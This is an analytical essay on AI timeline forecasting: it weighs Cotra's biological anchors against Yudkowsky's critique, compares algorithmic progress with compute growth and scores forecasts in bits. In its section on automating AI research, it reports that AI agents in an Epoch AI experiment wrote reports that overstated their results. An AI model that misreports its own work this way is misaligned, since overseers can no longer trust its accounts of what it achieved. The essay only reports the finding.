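Shulman argues that computation produces ideas by making experiments possible, and evidence that the gains from improved methods grow with scale has strengthened his argument. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement may look modest in a small test, and that some methods might do worse at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers without large computers would reject those methods without finding out that they do better at large scale.

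*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show what this implies. Let T be training computation and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual model is

capability = A × T

and the alternative, in which algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them, is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so both models give 10,000. If better algorithms raise A to 1,000 and the computers stay the same, capability rises tenfold in the first model and doesn't change in the second. If T also rises to 1,000, the second model gives a million, compared with 100,000 if A had stayed at 100. In the second model, therefore, the lower input is the bottleneck.

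The Transformer's later value depended on computation, but its discovery did not require an unusually large amount. The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the Transformer, took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips and already beat the alternatives. Many groups could have afforded that experiment and seen the idea's advantage if they had thought of it.

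It is also unclear what would happen if computation stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress might slow substantially. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that language models could keep improving because many useful changes don't depend on scale, although the changes with the largest gains in its table do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found ideas suited to large scales because computation was growing. If so, a freeze in computation might lead them to look for other kinds of ideas, and past data would be little help in estimating how many of those exist.

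### The guess that GPT would level off

In 2021 Yudkowsky made one fairly specific prediction about how far an existing algorithm would scale. He mostly suspected that if someone enlarged "the exact GPT architecture" to Cotra's brain-sized network and trained it with the methods of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". GPT-4 did not yet exist, so he used the name for the next step up from GPT-3.

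Nobody has done the experiment he described. Cotra's network has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3, and developers changed their methods long before reaching that size. Alexander reports that the scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's computation and its error, have mostly held so far. The error has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly, and every scaling curve flattens near that floor. The flattening does not show when a model's abilities stop growing, since a small drop in error can come with a large gain in ability.

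For a while the guess looked good. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for a record length of time, according to the group's July 2026 newsletter. Newer models have since moved far ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October newsletter that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, sixteen points above GPT-5, and that two other models scored even higher.

But these models do not follow the GPT recipe exactly. Developers added mixture of experts, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and reasoning at run time, in which a model writes out long chains of steps before it answers. The closest thing to a test of the old recipe was GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, which did not have the training that produces long reasoning. It improved on GPT-4o in many ways but did far worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a much cheaper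 model that had that training.

The prediction was wrong if it meant that AI would stay near GPT-4's level until someone replaced deep learning. If it was a claim about one fixed design, it remains untested, though the large gains developers made by changing the design are mild evidence for it. The difference between these readings matters less for Cotra's forecast, which allowed for improved methods, than for anyone who treats her figure as a guaranteed bound for the methods of 2020.

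### What counts as a paradigm shift

Whether those additions are paradigm shifts depends on how large a change must be to count as one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four paradigm shifts in language models since 2018: from training a model separately for each task, to prompting one large model with a few examples, to training on instructions and human feedback, and then to reasoning models that use tools. Alexander counts none since Cotra wrote. He thinks run-time reasoning did change the trend, visibly in 2024, but was not the kind of insight he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting.

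Yudkowsky's own examples of paradigm shifts are larger. He describes a move from programs that search through possible moves, to statistical methods that learn from data without a huge training phase, to neural networks that need a huge training phase. A reasoning model is still a large network trained by gradient descent, so by this standard it belongs to the same paradigm as GPT-3.

However, Yudkowsky also said that a relatively small shift would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut the computation needed by much more than half in two years. His example was mixture of experts, which he considered part of deep learning and did not expect to succeed, but it did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduces computation by a factor of 2, while *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates a factor of between 7 and 11. At Cotra's rate, savings of that size would take between two and ten years. Gundlach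 and colleagues also cite an estimate that the gain from reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though these models cost more to run.

These gains are large compared with Cotra's discount, but a factor of ten closes only one of the roughly eleven orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the median of her most heavily weighted anchor. A few such changes can easily be counted as faster algorithmic progress, which is how Alexander treats them.

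An average can hide a more important effect of reasoning, though. If reasoning were only equivalent to ten times the computation, a much larger model without it should do about as well on every task, but GPT-4.5's results in mathematics suggest that it doesn't. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that better algorithms can bring qualitatively new capabilities as well as greater efficiency. Reasoning may mostly save computation on some tasks, and on others it may bring new capabilities, as happened when chess programs passed the limits of Fritz.

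Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would replace it with a new paradigm. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the date, and thinks the evidence so far favours deep learning succeeding quickly.

### Whether AI can supply the ideas

If AI systems could invent new methods by themselves, developers could get new ideas by using more computation, and insight and computation would largely stop being separate bottlenecks. AI already does much of the research work other than coming up with ideas. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. By May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported that most people its author met at leading laboratories wrote code entirely through AI systems. The Decoder reports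 that Anthropic thinks its model Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models can come up with research ideas. Epoch AI asked AI agents to find a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but still fell short of it.

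The result is limited evidence against the idea that coding skill and a budget for experiments are enough to produce new methods. The test used a single discovery, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many competent human teams with the same starting point and budget might also have missed it. The agents' budget of thousands of dollars was also very small compared with what a large laboratory spends on experiments, so they may have lacked computation as well as insight.

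Models' abilities relevant to AI research are also growing fast and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Tests of models from the middle of the year may therefore not describe the following year's models.

### Observations that would decide the question

The cheapest useful experiment would be to run the GPT-2 backtest at full scale. If a carefully tuned LSTM matched GPT-2 using ten times as much computation, the Transformer would look much more like a way of saving computation than current extrapolations suggest. If the LSTM stopped improving before it matched GPT-2, the result would support Yudkowsky's stronger claim. For Go, researchers could run the programs of 2006 with 16 times AlphaGo's computation, then a thousand and a million times, to see whether they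 reach professional strength or level off below it.

A pause in the growth of computation would be more informative than either, because it would separate the effects of insight and computation, which have always risen together. If measured efficiency kept improving at the usual rate for several years on a fixed stock of chips, new ideas would not depend on growing hardware. If improvement slowed sharply, much of what people now call algorithmic progress would be a delayed effect of larger machines. Companies are still expanding their data centres, so the closest substitute is to compare laboratories with similar researchers and very different amounts of computation.

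Epoch AI's test could also show whether the agents lack computation or insight. Researchers could give the same model ten and then a hundred times the budget for experiments. A steady rise from 15% towards the human result would mean that computation had been the constraint. If the result stayed flat, but a single hint about the method then closed most of the gap, that would mean the model had lacked the insight to find the method itself.

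The best place to look for a missing idea is a weakness that persists for a long time as models grow. In July 2026 Epoch AI found that leading models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, which might mean that learning from experience needs a new method. Yet in the six months to October, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. If models trained with a hundred times more computation still can't learn from their own games, and a new method then lets a small model do so, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

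## Whether a range of twenty orders of magnitude says more than ignorance

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives 10^43 for rerunning evolution. Cotra's six anchors all lie between these two numbers, which are twenty orders of magnitude apart. A forecaster who says only that human-level AI will need some amount in that range excludes very little. At the pace Cotra expected, developers could afford an amount near the bottom of the range within a few years, but one near the top only after about 36 years.

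Yudkowsky complains that a forecast this wide can succeed by luck. Humbali, a character in his essay who lectures him about humility, offers a loose version of Moravec's forecast, in which AGI is unlikely to arrive while the best supercomputers perform only 10^7 operations per second and will probably have arrived by the time they perform 10^19. Yudkowsky answers that such a wide range makes a coincidental hit more likely and less amusing. He says something similar about Cotra's collection of anchors, that someone who spreads enough bets may get one right by coincidence.

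Even a very wide range can miss, and Humbali's apparently has. Training Grok 4 at 10^19 FLOP/s, the top of the range, would have taken about 19 months. xAI trained it in less time, so its computers had passed the top of the range by 2025, when nobody had AGI.

If the range turns out to contain the true requirement, how much that proves depends on how easily it could have happened by chance. If the requirement were equally likely to fall in any of 60 orders of magnitude, a range of 20 would contain it one time in three. Someone who had been sure of the range would then have given this result only three times the probability that someone guessing would have given it.

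### What would change if evolution took 10^60 operations

Commenters on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* debated whether so wide a range is informative, using the evolution anchor as their example. A critic asked what would change if Cotra's report had put brute-force evolution at 10^60 operations instead of 10^43. The critic thought nothing important would change, and concluded that the argument did not depend on the number. On this reading, Yudkowsky accepted that Open Philanthropy had calculated correctly but thought it had done the wrong calculation.

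A defender replied that the probabilities would change. If 20 orders of magnitude separate existing training runs from the upper limit, and the forecaster knows nothing else, each order gets about 5% of the probability. If 40 orders separate them, each gets about 2.5%. (Going from 10^43 to 10^60 adds 17 orders, so the exact figure is 2.7%.)

The date would change too. If probability is spread evenly across the range, the median is the midpoint, which is 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 in one case and 18.5 in the other. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, the median dates would be 2038 and 2053. If it kept growing at the observed 10.7-fold a year, the dates would be 2030 and 2038. The critic's hypothetical moves the forecast by 8 to 15 years, but only for someone who has no other evidence.

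The critic then asked whether, if a known method needs Y times more computation than people have, there is a 50% chance that some method needs only √Y times more. The defender accepted this as a first guess. Someone who believed that AGI was possible with 10^43 FLOP but not with 10^23 should think it has a 50% chance of being possible with 10^33. By the same reasoning, the next four orders of magnitude would bring a 20% chance of AGI. The defender did not think anyone would rely on this alone, but still preferred 20% to the estimates of most communities.

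### Spreading probability below a bound for a different method

An even spread depends on the choice of scale. If a forecaster spread the probability evenly over the number of FLOP, 90% of it would lie between 10^42 and 10^43. The defender spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, but would have chosen another scale for much larger ranges. For a number between 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), the defender would guess about 2^(2^50), which implies an even spread over the logarithm of the logarithm. From 10^23 to 10^43, that scale changes the answer only a little, giving a median of 10^31.4 and a 26% chance that the requirement falls in the first four orders of magnitude.

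The critic's better objection was that the bound comes from a method AI developers do not plan to use. Programmers often cut computation tenfold within the same basic algorithm, but a reduction by a factor of 10^10 almost always comes from a different kind of algorithm. The critic concluded that the amount of computation evolution used is almost no evidence about whether some other method could work with 10^30 operations, and that this would be equally true if evolution had used 10^70. Neural networks might also stop improving before they reached AGI, however much computation evolution had used.

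The defender replied that, in their experience with standard computer science problems, finding a very slow algorithm is often an important sign that a problem is solvable. They added that reductions such as from 10^40 to 10^30 seem routine, and that the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to that of a very different one.

Familiar problems give mixed support to the square-root rule. A program that sorts 20 items by trying every order may have to examine 2.4 × 10^18 of them, while merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 69 comparisons. The rule gives an estimate of more than 10^9, which is too high by seven orders of magnitude. To find the shortest round trip through 30 cities, a program could check 4 × 10^30 routes, but a method from the 1960s needs only about 10^12 steps. The rule gives 2 × 10^15, which is too high by about three orders of magnitude. For a good cipher,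 the rule's estimate would be far too low, because trying every key remains close to the best known attack. An even spread is reasonable for someone who can't tell which of these problems AGI most resembles.

The more probability a person had placed above the bound, the more it changes their estimate. Suppose someone's estimate, based only on machine learning, is a bell curve centred on 10^33 with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. That person already gives less than a 1% probability to amounts above 10^43, so moving the bound from there to 10^60 changes almost nothing, as the critic said. A bound at 10^43 is much more informative for someone who considered every order of magnitude up to 10^60 equally likely.

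Another commenter who had used an even spread called it only a reasonable first pass. It would be better to list every route to AGI and give each its own bell curve, roughly as Cotra did. But a forecaster who doubts that the list is complete should also doubt the resulting distribution, and an even spread is a crude way to allow for routes that nobody has thought of.

### The information in the range, in bits

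A bit is the amount of information gained when the number of equally likely possibilities halves. Narrowing a log-uniform range from 60 orders of magnitude to 20 gains

log₂(60 / 20) = 1.58 bits

Replacing the even spread over 20 orders with a bell curve gains a further

log₂(20 / 4.13σ) bits

where σ is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude and 4.13 is √(2πe), a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. Weighted by their probabilities, the medians of Cotra's six anchors have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders around a centre near 10^34.5. Each anchor is also uncertain by a few orders, so 4 is a fair value for σ.

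| Change in the forecast | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| Even spread over 60 orders → even spread over 20 | 1.58 |
| Even spread over 20 → bell curve, σ = 4 | 0.3 |
| Even spread over 20 → bell curve, σ = 3 | 0.7 |
| Even spread over 20 → bell curve, σ = 1.6 | 1.6 |

Most of the information comes from the end points. With a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude, the anchors between them add only about a sixth as much. To match the end points, the anchors would have to reduce the standard deviation to 1.6 orders, which is more precise than most of the individual inputs.

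Some of the information in the end points has nothing to do with biology. Suppose the original range of 60 orders of magnitude runs from a single operation to 10^60. No program had become an AGI with up to 10^23 operations, which removes 23 orders and provides 0.7 bits. The evolution estimate of 10^43 removes another 17 and provides 0.9 bits, slightly less than the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

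A small gain in bits can still make a large difference to a decision. An even spread gives a 20% chance to the first four orders above GPT-3, while a bell curve centred on 10^34.5 with σ at 4 gives them about 3%. The middle anchors therefore reduce the chance of early AGI almost sevenfold while adding only 0.3 bits. For someone deciding in 2020 whether to prepare for AGI within a few years, this reduction would have been one of the most important results. Its size depends on where Cotra placed the middle anchors, and their placement is much less certain than the amount of computation developers had already tried.

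### How completed training runs change the range

As developers complete larger training runs without producing AGI, a forecaster should move probability from the bottom of the range to amounts of computation that nobody has tried. If the range ends at 10^b and the largest run used 10^c, spreading the probability evenly gives each remaining order of magnitude a probability of 1/(b − c).

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of physical computation. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year since 2020, or roughly 240 times over five years, so the run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. The table shows how each figure changes the original range of 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP.

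| | Physical compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | About 10^29 |
| Orders of magnitude ruled out | 3.7 | 6 |
| Probability those orders had held | 18% | 30% |
| New probability of each remaining order | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| New probability of the next four orders | 25% | 29% |

The effective-compute column is the better comparison if the upper bound also refers to 2020 methods. But its figures are less precise than they look, because efficiency gains differ so much between tasks and scales.

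On that measure, the median requirement rises from 10^33 to 10^36 FLOP, but the chance that AGI needs no more than four more orders of magnitude also rises, from 20% to 29%. At the observed growth rate, the median date moves from about 2030 to about 2032. As long as growth is constant, a forecaster who follows this rule will move the date half a year later for every year that passes without AGI. That is half the rate Platt's law predicts, and it can happen without anyone adjusting the forecast to sound reasonable.

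The calculation assumes that a run with enough computation would have succeeded. If poor data or design gave such a run only a 70% chance of success, the six orders of magnitude that effective compute appears to rule out would keep about 11% of the probability, and each remaining order would get 6.3% instead of 7.1%.

It also assumes that ruling out some orders should raise the probability of all the others by the same factor. A commenter in another discussion of computation and timelines used a coin game to explain why this can be wrong. A player tosses two coins and scores 1 if the first lands heads. If the first lands tails, the player scores 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. If someone reveals only that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 becomes impossible. Scaling up the other two probabilities by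 the same factor would give 67% and 33%, but the correct probabilities are 50% each, because the tosses are independent and the first coin is still equally likely to have landed heads or tails.

How a training run failed similarly affects what we should expect from larger ones. If performance has stopped improving, larger runs of the same kind are less promising too. If the model came close to human level, the orders of magnitude just above it should gain the most probability. Under the even spread, a near miss has the same effect as a model that can do nothing useful. The models of 2026 can do many tasks that take people hours, which the models of 2020 could not. That is a reason to put extra probability on the next few orders of magnitude, although it doesn't show how many are needed.

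### Why doubt does not imply a later date

Humbali also argues that anyone unsure of an early forecast should move towards a later one. Yudkowsky's forecast puts more probability on the years before 2050 than Cotra's does, so it has lower entropy, meaning it is less spread out. Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky should adopt a more spread-out distribution with a later median, to the extent that he might be wrong.

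Yudkowsky answers with a much more spread-out distribution. Suppose somebody reasons that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably take about another 50,000, which puts the median 50,000 years away. This forecast is extremely humble by Humbali's measure, but it implies roughly a 99% chance that nobody builds AGI in the next thousand years. Humbali admits that anyone who claimed that would seem overconfident.

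The example works because a forecaster can be very unsure of the exact date and still be very confident about a particular period. Spreading probability over hundreds of thousands of years leaves very little for this century. Entropy also depends on which quantity the forecaster measures. A distribution that is even over years is not even over orders of magnitude of computation, so "maximum uncertainty" does not identify a single forecast.

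Humbali then says that a median about 30 years away expresses as much uncertainty as anyone can reasonably have. A later median would imply that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will, both of which sound overconfident to Humbali. Yudkowsky replies that the 30-year median is just another guess, which he thinks comes from bad reasoning, and that doubting his own model gives him no particular reason to adopt that guess.

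The same amount of doubt about a model can make a forecast later or earlier, depending on what the forecaster would believe if the model were wrong. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and they are 70% sure of the model. If their best alternative gives a 20% chance, the combined probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If the alternative gives a 90% chance, the combined probability is 69%.

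Other forecasts are still worth considering, since a good forecasting record or a specific piece of evidence can be a reason to move towards somebody else's view. Yudkowsky says that he shifts his own dates later because events tend to take longer than he first expects, but that he doesn't shift them towards 2050 in particular. He also says that Open Philanthropy does not argue like Humbali.

### Choosing a fair ignorance prior

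The gain of 1.58 bits depends on starting with a range of 60 orders of magnitude. Starting with 30 would reduce the gain to 0.6 bits, and starting with 200 would increase it to 3.3. Someone can therefore make biological anchors look informative by comparing them with a forecaster who knows almost nothing.

Open Philanthropy has used a different starting point, which treats time, researcher-years or computation spent on AI as a series of failed trials. It applies Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely and updates after each trial. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

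m / (n + m + 1)

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, there had been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24/95, or about 25%. The median date for AGI is 2097. If the trials instead begin 50,000 years ago, the same rule gives Yudkowsky's median of 50,000 more years and a 2% chance of AGI in the next thousand.

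A trial can also be defined as a tenfold increase in computation. After 20 failed increases, the chance of success in the next four is 4/25, or 16%, which is close to the 20% that the defender got from evolution's upper bound. Counting researcher-years would also tend to raise the chance of AGI soon, because AI research has grown so much that a few years now contain a large share of all the work ever done. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that people who use this framework will reach different results.

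The 50,000-year prior is a poor comparison because it doesn't reflect that people now have computers and are trying to build AGI. An even spread over 60 orders of magnitude is a little better, but a forecaster in 2020 also knew how quickly computation was growing and what neural networks could do with it. A fair test of biological anchors should compare them with a forecast that uses all this evidence and leaves out only the evidence from brains and evolution.

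*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* uses an easier standard for informativeness, a comparison with conventional wisdom and perhaps "semi-informative priors" (estimates like the one based on failed trials). An upper bound could be very informative by that standard and still add almost nothing to a forecast that already extrapolates from machine learning.

### Scoring the anchors against ignorance

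The logarithmic score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, makes the comparison exact. Subtracting the score of an ignorance prior shows how many bits better or worse the forecast did than the prior. The table uses a prior spread evenly over the 60 orders of magnitude from 10^0 to 10^60 and treats the computation AGI needs, in 2020 FLOP, as if it were known. The bell curve is again centred on 10^34.5 with a σ of 4.

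| AGI needs (FLOP) | Even spread, 10^23 to 10^43 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| 10^35 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| 10^41 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 10^48 | Infinitely worse | −5.6 |

The infinite penalty comes from giving no probability to anything above 10^43. Cotra avoided this mistake by leaving a 10% chance that no anchor was high enough.

One event could show that a forecast was badly wrong, but not that the anchors in the middle were useful. The bell curve's advantage over the even spread is greatest near 10^35, and even there it is only one bit, or odds of two to one. Forecasters also won't directly observe the minimum computation AGI needs. They will see how much the first successful developer used, which may be far more than necessary, and will have to convert that amount into 2020 FLOP.

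Researchers could get a better answer by applying the method to many simpler abilities, such as a bee's navigation or a mouse's vision. Before each test, they would use the animal's nervous system to predict how much training computation a machine needs to match the ability. They would make a second prediction from trends in machine learning alone, then compare the scores. If the biological prediction scored 0.3 bits better per case on average, researchers would need about two dozen independent cases to reach odds of 100 to one that biology helped. At 1.58 bits per case, they would need about four.
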